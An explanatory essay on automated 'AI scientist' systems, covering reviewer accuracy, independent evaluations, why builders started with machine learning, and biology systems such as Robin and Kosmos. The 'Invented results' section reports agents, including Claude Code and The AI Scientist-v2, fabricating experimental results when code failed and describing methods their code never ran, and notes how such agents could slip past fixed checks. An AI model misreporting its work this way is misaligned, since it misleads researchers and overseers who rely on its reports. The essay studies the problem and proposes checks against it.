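The automated reviewer follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, another of the main machine learning conferences. Ordinary software extracts the text from the PDF. A language model then lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses, scores its soundness, presentation and contribution, gives it an overall mark from 1 to 10, and recommends accepting or rejecting it. The model writes five independent reviews this way. It then acts as an area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and combines the five into one decision.

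The 2024 version of the automated reviewer ran on GPT-4o, and *The AI Scientist* tested it on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. Yamada and colleagues later switched to OpenAI's o4-mini, which did better. Neither version searches the literature, so the reviewer judges originality from what the model learned in training.

To test a reviewer like this, researchers need papers that experts have already judged, including ones they rejected. Without rejected papers, they can't measure how often the reviewer accepts a weak one. Most journals publish only what they accept. Yamada and colleagues say that ICLR is the only major machine learning conference to release all its decisions, which anyone can read on OpenReview. The builders' own field therefore supplied the expert decisions needed to test the reviewer, as well as the code and data for the experiments.

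The team tested the model on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a separate set from 2025. Decisions on the older papers might have been in the model's training data, but decisions on the 2025 papers were not. The model's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 0.69 on the older set and 0.66 on the newer one. Memorization may have helped a little, but it can't explain most of the model's accuracy.

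### What equal accuracy hides

For a human comparison, Yamada and colleagues used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. The team treated one committee's decisions as correct and counted how often the other agreed.

| Measure | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
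| Ordinary accuracy | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| False-positive rate (share of rejected papers it would accept) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| False-negative rate (share of accepted papers it would reject) | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates:

$$1-\frac{0.52+0.17}{2}\approx 0.66$$

The automated reviewer and the human committee get the same result because their error rates are reversed. The committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers that the other committee had accepted, while the automated reviewer would accept about half the papers that ICLR rejected.

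When a system can produce papers this cheaply, accepting weak papers is a more serious error than rejecting good ones. Suppose it writes 1,000 papers, of which 100 deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the automated reviewer would accept 83 of the good papers and 468 of the others, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. A human committee would accept 48 good papers and 153 others, so 24% of its accepted papers would be good. Neither is a reliable filter, and the error rates may differ for machine-written papers.

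The two columns are based on different papers, from different conferences and years. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison inexact and may explain the automated reviewer's higher F1 score. F1 combines the share of good papers that a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are good, so it tends to be higher when more of the papers are good. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 test, while the NeurIPS committee used as the standard had accepted 27%. With the same error rates and 27% good papers, the automated reviewer's F1 would fall from 0.67 to about 0.51, almost the same as the human figure.

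The reviewer's leniency also depends heavily on its prompt. With the standard prompt, it accepted 45% of the papers that had been rejected. Telling it to accept when unsure raised this to 88%, while telling it to reject when unsure lowered it to 18%, close to the human rate. The stricter prompt also raised ordinary accuracy from 0.65 to 0.74. The team kept the standard prompt because balanced accuracy hardly changed, but the stricter one seems better for filtering large numbers of generated papers.

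Changing the model can have just as large an effect. With one review per paper, GPT-4o rejected 88% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Readers can therefore learn little from an "accept" verdict unless they know which model and prompt produced it.

The ranking of papers is slightly more informative. In the 2025 test, the reviewer would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

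With its standard prompt, the automatic reviewer recommended rejecting all three workshop submissions. After the team adjusted the prompt to a workshop's lower standard, the reviewer accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. This is encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would give the same result a third of the time.

Yamada and colleagues also used the reviewer to measure their system's progress. Papers from newer language models and longer searches got higher scores. They infer from this that future versions will be much better. They may well be right, but the reviewer is given only the finished text, so some of the gain could come from better writing rather than better science.

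### An independent test

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the 2024 system on a topic they chose themselves and reported the results in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Their template trained a simple recommendation algorithm on 100,000 film ratings, and they asked the system for ways to reduce the algorithm's energy use. Writing the template took 15 hours, and an undergraduate did most of the work. They supplied two example ideas, and the system, running on GPT-4o, added ten more.

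The novelty check passed all 12 ideas, including several that were already well known. One example the researchers gave was e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data. The database the system searches contained papers using that exact name, but the system still labeled the idea new and didn't cite them.

Five of the 12 ideas failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't fix. The other seven became papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. The system had up to five rounds to improve each experiment, but in four of the seven completed projects the code's length changed by at most four characters after the first round. This suggests that the system made little use of its scores, although it may have kept experimenting, since some edits leave the length unchanged.

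The e-fold experiment shows how a metric can support a false claim. The system planned to compare four settings, but its code used only the first. It also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison, and the new method then appeared to perform better. According to Beel and colleagues, that is impossible because e-fold's design can save energy but can't improve performance. In another paper, the system claimed to have made training more efficient because the time fell from 116 to 115 seconds. It didn't address whether the difference could be due to chance or discuss the increase in memory use.

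The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, often because they relied on a single small dataset. This criticism was fair, although the template provided no other dataset. But the reviewer missed the serious problems, including faulty results, missing sections and, in one paper, a conclusion that was still placeholder text.

The researchers then gave the reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted. It accepted only one, which the human reviewers had rejected. This seems to contradict the leniency in the 2025 results, but the researchers used GPT-4o, which was also very strict in Yamada and colleagues' comparison of models.

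This study was small, with one template and one dataset, and it used a language model that is now old. It is still useful because people with no stake in the system chose the subject. Beel and colleagues compare the output to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment, but they consider even that impressive at $6 a paper.

### Invented results

Some of the worst errors come from agents that report experiments they never ran. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research topics from machine learning workshops. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a detailed proposal to carry out for each of ten topics. In eight cases, the results it reported came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the assigned experiment.

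The agent's logs showed that when its code crashed or a software component was missing, it sometimes wrote a program that generated plausible results and carried on, even when its instructions told it not to make up results. An agent that can write an experiment can just as easily write a program that prints the expected answer, which partly offsets the convenience of code.

Reviewers could sometimes spot a problem from the paper alone. One noticed that random guessing scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. But language-model judges with access to the code and logs found more cases than people who mainly read the papers. That access gives them an advantage over The AI Scientist's reviewer, which reads only the final text. Yamada and colleagues chose that design to match how human reviewers work, and they suggest that adding logs could improve future versions.

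Chen and colleagues also tested The AI Scientist-v2 on the ten topics. Almost all of its papers contained invented results and described methods that the code didn't carry out. The test used o4-mini throughout and allowed one attempt per topic, whereas people had picked the workshop papers from many attempts. The true count could be higher because the human checkers looked only at problems that a language model had already flagged.

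For overall quality, *MLR-Bench* averages the scores of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ten experienced reviewers also scored papers. The gap between a model's score and a reviewer's was not significantly larger than the gap between two reviewers' scores, which the researchers take as evidence that the judges are reliable. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the gaps are the same size, and the average hides a sharp disagreement between the two judges. The table shows the overall marks out of ten for The AI Scientist-v2 and for MLR-Agent, the researchers' own system.

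| Judge | The AI Scientist-v2 | MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 4.25 | 3.95 |

Each judge scores a different system more than two points higher, yet the two systems' average scores are almost equal. MLR-Agent ran its experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the Claude judge may have been biased towards work from the same model, but the study didn't test this. If the study had used only one judge, the choice of judge would have determined which system appeared clearly better.

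### Mistakes that a simple program could catch

A short program can catch many of the errors that reviewers missed, without an expert or a language model. It can look for test examples that also appear in the training data. It can check that every number in a results table matches the experiment's log, that a claimed improvement is actually an improvement, and that the baseline and the new method used the same calculation. These checks would have caught the overlap in the workshop paper and the worse result that the denoising paper reported as an improvement.

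Such checks are easy to automate in machine learning because the data, code and results are all files. Biologists can automate some of them too, such as comparing a paper with instrument readings. But no program can determine from those files alone whether the right compound went into the well.

An agent can still get around a fixed set of checks. If it runs a program that makes up results, the log will match the paper. A checker would then have to confirm that the code trained a real model on the real data, which is harder but possible because the code is available to inspect.

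Working out why a method succeeds is harder to automate. In the denoising project, the new design may have worked only because it made the network larger. Training a standard network of the same size would help settle this and take very little compute, but someone has to suspect that size is the explanation and run that experiment before a metric can compare the two.

Novelty is also hard to judge, even though the literature is online. The e-fold case should have been easy, because an exact search for the name would have found the earlier papers. More often, the same idea appears under different names, and deciding whether two methods are the same requires understanding both. *AutoResearch AI* finds a similar pattern across the field, with systems already strong at searching, drafting and coding but much weaker at validating results and rejecting poor directions.

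### Is the idea worth testing?

Researchers have to choose between ideas before any experiment has produced a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can make this choice in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this research consists of ordinary machine learning experiments, but its importance often depends on predictions about future systems, and nobody can check those predictions yet.

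The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% when the team counted only revised marks that a researcher felt strongly confident about. For the final test, the team also required the proposals in a pair to differ by at least two marks and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

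The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most of the others did no better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But the results give little sign that this kind of judgement improves along with coding.

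Some of the models' errors arose because they often focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, even though the researchers had told them not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions, much closer to the human estimate. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

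The human figure also needs caution because it applies to pairs the team selected for being clear-cut. The low initial agreement suggests that many real choices are closer. *TASTE* measures whether a model shares researchers' preferences, not whether the preferred projects would have succeeded.

Automation works much better on safety problems that already have a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and their strongest methods significantly reduced these failures. People had already decided that the problems mattered and built the tests for them.

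Other researchers have tried to turn judgement into a metric. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which other papers cite them:

$$V(t)=\frac{dC}{dt}$$

Here $C$ is the total number of citations by time $t$. A language model has to predict which research approaches will do well on this measure. A program can calculate the answer without asking an expert, and citations reflect whether other researchers found a paper useful. But they also depend on how famous the authors are and how fashionable the subject is, and they take months or years to accumulate. At this stage, machine learning loses most of its advantage over biology, because even a five-minute experiment can't show whether its result will matter.

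## Did the builders choose machine learning because it was easy or because it was their own field?

Cheap experiments, code and automatic scores made machine learning easy to automate, but that may not be why researchers started there. People tend to automate work they already know, because they can tell a good result from a bad one and usually have the equipment. Machine learning researchers built The AI Scientist, so both explanations fit it equally well. Teams from other fields are a better test of whether ease or familiarity determined the choice.

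### Teams and their targets

| System or organisation | Builders' background | Field | Who or what ran the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Chemical engineering | Chemistry | A robot, with people moving the plates |
| FutureHouse | Brain research and computational chemistry | Biology | Mostly people |
| data-to-paper | A group with roots in a biology faculty | Public health, medicine and politics | Mostly nobody, because the data already existed |
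| The AI Scientist | Machine learning | Machine learning | The system itself |

Three of the four systems worked in their builders' own field. The match is looser for data-to-paper, whose builders were biologists but whose datasets included tweets by members of Congress. Those datasets were convenient, which is slight evidence that the builders chose them for ease.

Knowing a field matters most when judging the results. To assess the three workshop papers, Yamada and colleagues relied on "the human AI researchers on our team", whose review found the overlap between training and test data. A team without biologists would struggle to review a paper on yeast in the same way.

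Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, describe difficulties that arise when machine learning researchers work in other fields. Machine learning researchers tend to judge a model by how well it predicts, while scientists in other fields also want to know the mechanism and confirm it by experiment. For example, a model might predict rainfall accurately only because it has learned the seasonal cycle in its training data, and then fail when the climate changes. Channing and Ghosh add that machine learning researchers may not know which problems in another field are worth solving. They argue from examples and didn't measure how teams choose their subjects, but these difficulties would give any team a good reason to stay in its own field.

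Chemists also knew how to build such systems, so the early focus on machine learning can't be explained by only machine learning researchers having the skills. Andrew White, a computational chemist who helped create ChemCrow, had early access to GPT-4, and MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025) credits him with the first large language model agent for science.

### Why FutureHouse chose biology

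White and Sam Rodriques founded FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit, to build an AI scientist. Rodriques trained as a theoretical physicist. According to Freethink's *Can we automate science?*, he came to think that physics had too few unsolved problems left, and turned to inventing technologies for brain mapping, gene therapy and measuring gene activity. He could have gone back to theoretical physics if he had wanted the research that needed the least laboratory work.

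Rodriques (2023), in *Announcing FutureHouse*, gave other reasons for choosing biology. He expected biology to do more for humanity in the coming decades than any other science, through medicine, food security and the climate. He also thought biologists could no longer keep up with their own methods. A single experiment can test tens of thousands of hypotheses, but nobody has time to devise that many, or to read the thousands of biology papers that appear each day. This worry began during his doctoral research on the brain. He told MIT that even if scientists had all the information they needed to explain how the brain works, they wouldn't know it, because nobody could read it all.

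Rodriques had another reason, which was the difficulty of testing an AI scientist. Games such as Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, and science has neither. He called human scientists working on real projects "the closest thing we have to ground truth", so FutureHouse set up its own wet lab. He also liked that so much of biology is still unknown, because a system can't do well there just by fitting known answers.

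This doesn't mean biology is easy, but ease did influence which parts of it FutureHouse automated. Rodriques told Duoto, in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, that he began by working out which tasks are easy for people and which are easy for AI. Flipping burgers is easy for a person but hard for a robot, while mathematical proofs seem to be the reverse. FutureHouse then focused on searching the literature, forming hypotheses and analysing data. In March 2025, people still designed and performed most of its experiments.

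FutureHouse even had to write its own test, whereas machine learning researchers could have downloaded one. White told Duoto that the team needed a test that was "automatic and fast" to improve its literature-search agent, so it wrote about 250 hard questions. Professional biologists scored about 67% and FutureHouse's latest models 90%. White admitted that the questions were closer to trivia than to real science.

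Rodriques explained the lack of laboratory automation by comparing research to building cars. A company that wants 100,000 identical cars buys a specialised robot for each step, but someone building a car for the first time uses a machine shop. Discovery research is mostly like building a car for the first time. He told Freethink in 2024 that each of FutureHouse's robots could do only one thing. He was optimistic that robots that could handle pipettes and load centrifuges could arrive within five years, but thought one that could inject a mouse in the tail vein was much further off.

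### AI that improves AI

A discovery in machine learning might improve the next version of the system that made it, which isn't true of a discovery about yeast. This gives builders a reason to choose machine learning even if another field were just as easy and familiar.

*The AI Scientist* presents the project as a way to bring AI agents to "the entire research process of AI itself", and cites proposals for automating AI research from as early as 1991. Jeff Clune, one of the project's three supervisors, had made such a proposal himself in *AI-GAs* (2019), where he argued that hand-designed parts of AI systems eventually give way to learned ones.

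Clune's clearest example was computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand. They then designed detectors for features such as edges and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012 they trained whole systems on data, which worked better and suited a wider range of tasks. He expected the design of AI to go the same way. An automated search had already found the network with the best score on ImageNet, a popular image-recognition test.

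He therefore proposed an AI-generating algorithm, which would produce general AI by learning as much as possible for itself. It would need to do three things automatically:

- design the structure of neural networks
- invent the algorithms by which they learn
- create the environments in which they train

He pointed to evolution as proof that a simple process can produce intelligence, although it needed an unfathomable amount of computation.

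The AI Scientist is much more modest than Clune's proposal. It describes its proposed changes in ordinary language and writes them up for people to read. In 2024 it ran on other companies' language models, and its findings did not feed back into them. It keeps a growing archive of ideas, a method taken from research on evolutionary computation, but the main thing it shares with Clune's proposal is ambition.

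Sakana AI stated that ambition openly in 2024, saying it aimed to use the process for self-improving AI research with open models. According to the same announcement, the company had already used language models to discover new objective functions for tuning other language models, and the results encouraged it to try automating research as a whole. It seems more likely that the company was extending its own work than that it compared the sciences and picked the easiest.

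The largest companies now have similar plans. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI says it met its September 2026 target, which was an AI system that does clearly specified pieces of research when people direct it. Some of these would keep an experienced scientist busy for several days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its plans don't show which explanation is right, because all of them fit. Machine learning is OpenAI's own field, machine learning experiments run on computers, and the company profits from better models.

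A builder who wants better AI doesn't have to work on machine learning. Rodriques described an AI scientist as a key step towards more capable and better-aligned general intelligence, but he thought biology was the ideal place to develop one.

### Showing what the technology can do

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI systems for science are usually "built to demonstrate what the technology can do" rather than to meet the most pressing scientific needs. They call this technology push, where researchers have a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it. The opposite is demand pull, where researchers start from a need and build whatever would meet it.

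They connect technology push to the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. As evidence, they cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% drop in the range of topics studied. This is consistent with their criticism but doesn't prove it, since the study covered scientists who use AI of any kind, not the builders of AI scientist systems.

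There is also an economic side to the argument. In most uses of machine learning, making a good prediction is the expensive part and checking it is cheap. In science, Bisht and colleagues say, checking costs far more. If a system proposes $n$ candidates, and each costs $c_p$ to predict and $c_v$ to check, the total is

$$n\,(c_p + c_v)$$

Suppose 100 proposals cost $1 each and checking each one takes a six-sample RNA experiment at $2,064. Halving the cost of the experiments would save $103,200, compared with $50 for halving the cost of the proposals. Bisht and colleagues conclude that builders should concentrate on faster and more accurate experiments and simulations, or on quick calculations that agree better with slow ones. They expect less from agents that combine existing tools.

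The conclusion doesn't follow from the costs alone. If better proposals doubled the share that turned out to be right, researchers would need half as many experiments to find the same number of good candidates, again saving about $103,200. Expensive checking can therefore make good predictions more valuable, and AlphaFold, one of the successes that Bisht and colleagues praise, is a prediction program. The disagreement is about whether agents that combine existing tools produce better proposals, which depends on their results.

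The charge of technology push fits The AI Scientist fairly well. Sakana AI called the 2024 work a "first demonstration", and small machine learning experiments avoid the expensive checking that makes other sciences difficult. The charge is a good reason not to treat the system's success as evidence about laboratory science, but it's a weaker criticism of the decision to start with machine learning, because a new system's mistakes cost less on small networks than on cells. It fits FutureHouse less well, since Rodriques started from the need to deal with more papers than anyone could read.

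### Which explanation does better?

A team's expertise predicts its choice of field better than ease does. Coscientist's builders were chemical engineers and chose chemistry, although they could have avoided handling any plates by asking GPT-4 to run experiments on small neural networks. FutureHouse chose biology knowing that its staff would have to do the bench work.

Ease is a better predictor than the builders' own field of who could finish the research cycle without people. Coscientist appeared 16 months before The AI Scientist, yet machine learning researchers were the first to get from an idea through new experiments to a paper. The chemists may not have been trying to do the same thing, which would weaken this comparison. Coscientist's builders didn't set out to produce papers, and FutureHouse's stated mission was to build "semi-autonomous" systems. But Rodriques gave Freethink a practical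 reason for keeping people at the bench, which was that general-purpose laboratory automation didn't exist yet.

Ease also seems to affect which problem a team chooses within its own field. King's group picked a kind of yeast genetics that suited a robot, and the machine learning researchers picked networks small enough to train in minutes or hours.

The instructions that accompany the code for *The AI Scientist* list six templates that outsiders contributed after its release. Three concern machine learning tasks such as classifying images. The others cover infectious disease, quantum chemistry and earthquake prediction. All six run in software, and the instructions restrict the system to "ideas that can be expressed in code".

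The disease template best supports the expertise explanation. It is named after SEIR, a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people and calculates how many move from one group to the next. A computer can run a basic version in seconds, so the original team could probably have included something like it, but all three of the team's own templates were about machine learning.

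Even so, machine learning is the easier subject, because a trained network is itself the object of study, whereas someone would still have to compare a simulated epidemic with data from actual outbreaks. Machine learning therefore had an advantage over some other computational fields as well as over laboratory work.

### Evidence that would separate them

The comparison so far rests on a handful of teams, most of them known because their systems worked. A list of all attempts, including failures, with the builders' disciplines and the fields they considered, would be much stronger evidence. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) did part of this work in *Autonomous Research Agents*, screening 125 candidate works and coding 26 of them on seven points, such as which stages of research a system covers and where people step in. The seven points don't include the builders' discipline, and adding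 it would still leave too few systems from other fields, because the survey focuses on AI and machine learning research, where code and experiments are easiest to inspect.

Teams that left their own field would be the most useful cases for telling the two explanations apart. Chemists and biologists who wanted full automation should have moved into machine learning or simulation if ease matters more, or stayed where they were and accepted some manual work if expertise does. Rodriques did change fields, but he had become a biologist long before he founded FutureHouse and had to make this choice.

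The builders' own explanations help only a little, because they appeared after the system worked. The 2024 paper emphasises automating AI research, while the journal article by Yamada and colleagues emphasises that the experiments run on a computer. Both reasons may be sincere, but planning notes showing which other fields the team considered, and why it rejected them, would be more convincing.

A team could test the effect of ease directly by giving the same system the same budget in machine learning, epidemic modelling and yeast genetics, then asking experts in each field to judge the results without knowing how the system produced them. The outside templates already provide some of the software, but they show only that the system can run in a field, so experts would still have to read the papers.

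## How do biology systems work when people run the experiments or the data already exist?

A biology system can work without an automated laboratory if people run the experiments it proposes, as they do for FutureHouse's Robin, or if it analyses existing data, as data-to-paper did in 2024. Two later systems, Kosmos and Biomni, also work mostly on existing data. Either way, people do the physical work, and the system handles only text, code and data files.

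### How Robin chose its experiment

Robin looks for new uses for existing drugs. Such uses can go unnoticed for years. Researchers understood by 2010 how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts in cells, but it took another decade for a large screening experiment to show that the same action protects hearing. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could find such a connection by reading. They gave it the name of one disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness.

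Robin combines three agents. Crow writes short summaries of the scientific literature, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses data by writing and running code. Robin first drew on 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease, each with a way to test drugs on cells. Its top choice was to increase phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the retina. RPE cells use phagocytosis to swallow and digest the worn-out tips of the retina's light-sensing cells. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 drugs that might increase phagocytosis in these cells.

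A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them two at a time. Robin converted the wins and losses into scores with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each proposal $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

A proposal of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded results. The judge compared all 45 possible pairs of the ten proposed experiments. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, so it compared a random sample of 300.

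The team asked specialists to compare pairs of drugs, then had another language model turn their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the specialists' top ten, more than twice as many as chance would give. When given the same pair again, the judge chose the same winner 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the specialists.

Matching specialists' preferences doesn't show that the top choices will succeed, as in the TASTE study of research proposals. A reader commenting on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggests checking this by testing a few low-ranked drugs alongside the favourites and comparing their success rates.

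The prompts also steered Robin towards experiments with "simplicity, speed of readout, biological relevance" and towards compounds that a laboratory could buy. Ease influenced the choice of experiment, as it did with King's yeast robots.

### Testing the drugs

People grew ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human RPE cells, until they covered the bottom of each well, then left them to mature for seven days. The cells then spent an hour with a drug and three more with tiny beads that glow once they reach the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. A flow cytometer, an instrument that passes cells through laser beams one at a time, measured the glow. Control wells received the drugs' solvent without a drug, and wells without beads showed how much light came from the cells themselves.

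Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of real light-sensing cells. The researchers used beads instead because they were available. They also had to work out the detailed procedure, since Robin produces only an outline.

The preprint lists five candidates for the first round, one of which combined two compounds, but *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) says that people tested ten. The preprint's table of 21 compounds fits ten better, because two rounds of ten candidates, one of them a pair, would make 21.

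The best drug in the first round was Y-27632, a research compound that blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. It nearly doubled phagocytosis, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the newsletter The Batch about the version of the study *Nature* published in May 2026.

Robin next recommended RNA sequencing to find which genes the drug affected. People ran the experiment and matched the sequences to the human genome, and Finch compared the treated and untreated cells. One gene, ABCA1, was three times as active in the treated cells, with an adjusted p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-83}$. ABCA1 codes for a pump that removes cholesterol and other fats from cells, and RPE cells need this pump to stay healthy.

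A p-value this small makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the cause is less clear. Cells might switch on ABCA1 whenever they swallow more beads, whether or not Y-27632 is the reason. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further experiments to tell whether the changes in gene activity are specific to Y-27632. The comparison also can't show whether ABCA1 helps increase phagocytosis or only accompanies it.

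### Ripasudil and the size of the effect

Robin used the first-round results to propose more drugs, and people tested ten of them. This time the best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

In the preprint, Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold. A person who analysed the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The preprint describes one difference between the two methods, a correction for background light, but the background was minimal, so the correction probably doesn't explain the gap. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that Finch's figure in the *Nature* version is 1.89-fold, much closer to the human one.

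The lower figures weaken one of the preprint's main claims. Ghareeb and colleagues had presented ripasudil's superiority over Y-27632 as a sign that Robin improves its ideas with feedback. But an increase of 1.75 or 1.89 times is no better than the near doubling from Y-27632. Ripasudil's dose was also five times higher, at 100 micromolar compared with 20. The second round found a drug that is easier to give to patients because it is already approved for use in the eye, but there is little evidence that the drug is stronger.

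Finch's analysis also varies from run to run, even with the same data and instructions, so Robin can launch ten analyses and look for a consensus. In the RNA experiment, the team used eight and checked which genes most of them identified. Comparing runs won't correct a mistake they all share. The team says Finch still relies heavily on specialists to write its prompts.

Rodriques and colleagues report that a small team took 2.5 months to go from the first idea for Robin to submitting the paper. That is fast for a biology study that includes building the system, and it suggests that much of the work was ordinary software. The team also found that Robin nearly always used its tools in the same order, so they replaced the agent that coordinated the tools with a fixed script.

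Nobody has shown that ripasudil helps people with dry macular degeneration. The original experiments used a cell line and artificial beads, and cells that take in more beads may not clear more natural debris or preserve more of a patient's sight. The 2026 version adds tests on primary human RPE stem cells. It also proposes a second drug, KL001, which acts on the cell's daily clock and has never been given to a person. Both drugs would need further laboratory work and clinical trials.

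### Was the idea new?

FutureHouse presents ripasudil as a treatment that nobody had previously proposed for the dry form of the disease. Several parts of the idea were already in print, though:

- A 2017 review discussed ROCK as a possible drug target in diseases of the retina.
- Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had already screened for compounds that increase phagocytosis in human RPE cells.
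- Wang, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Ripasudil in a Model of Pigmentary Glaucoma*, measured phagocytosis in a different type of eye cell after treatment with ripasudil.
- Mao and Finnemann reported in 2021 that blocking ROCK restores phagocytosis in RPE cells that lack a receptor they normally need for it. The Robin preprint cites this paper.

In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran quotes the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who thought the team would readily admit that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. The team replied that it knew of no other group that had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration, and that the idea would have been very hard to reach without its agents. It agreed that the hypothesis was not a "move 37", the surprising move that helped the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion.

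The first half of the reply may well be right, and none of the four earlier papers contradicts it. The second half is harder to believe, because Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in RPE cells, and a specialist asking the same question could have found the same answer. But a system for finding new uses for old drugs is supposed to combine known facts, and the combination could still be valuable if nobody had acted on it.

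### Co-Scientist and the Virtual Lab

Google's Co-Scientist, which appeared in *Nature* on the same day as Robin, concentrates on producing hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of agents that propose ideas, criticise them and combine the best ones. The agents also hold simulated debates between pairs of ideas, and the results determine each idea's Elo rating, a measure best known from chess. In the usual chess version, an idea with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

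$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

This is the same model that Robin uses, with $s = 10^{R/400}$. A 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time.

Google compares the tournament to the methods behind AlphaGo, but here a language model picks the winner, so a high rating shows only that an idea did well in debate. Google says most of the computing goes into checking ideas against papers and databases. This should help remove false claims, but a new hypothesis still needs an experiment.

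People have run some of those experiments. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press release on both systems, reports that drugs and combinations proposed by Co-Scientist for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, showed potential in cell lines. The system also suggested new drug targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that the fibrosis work was published separately in *Advanced Science*. As with Robin, these results don't show a benefit in patients.

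The Virtual Lab, from Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub in San Francisco, worked on a more clearly computational problem, redesigning nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to attach to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* explains that a person creates a "principal investigator" agent, which assembles a team of specialist agents. Another agent looks for errors.

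The agents built a design procedure out of existing programs. It started with four known nanobodies, used one program to evaluate mutations, and used two others, including a version of AlphaFold, to model how the altered nanobodies would fit the virus. It then ranked the designs by a weighted score. This score was an automatic metric, much like the ones in machine learning, and it let the system evaluate many designs before anyone made one.

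Laboratory tests checked 92 designs. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports that expression levels were high and that two designs stood out. One, with four mutations, gained binding to the JN.1 and KP.3 variants, and the other gained binding to JN.1. A nanobody can bind to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells, so this is a weaker result than the neutralisation that the Kosmos paper credits to the Virtual Lab's nanobodies.

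### Kosmos

Kosmos doesn't have to wait for an experiment because it starts with existing data. It comes from Edison Scientific, where FutureHouse's founders also supervise research. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours without further help.

In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks, such as running a statistical test or searching for papers about a gene. It stores summaries of the results in a "world model", a structured record that it uses to choose the next tasks. This lets many agents work on the same problem without losing track of it. An average run involves 166 data-analysis tasks, 36 literature searches, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. It ends with three or four reports in which each statement links to the code or paper it is based on.

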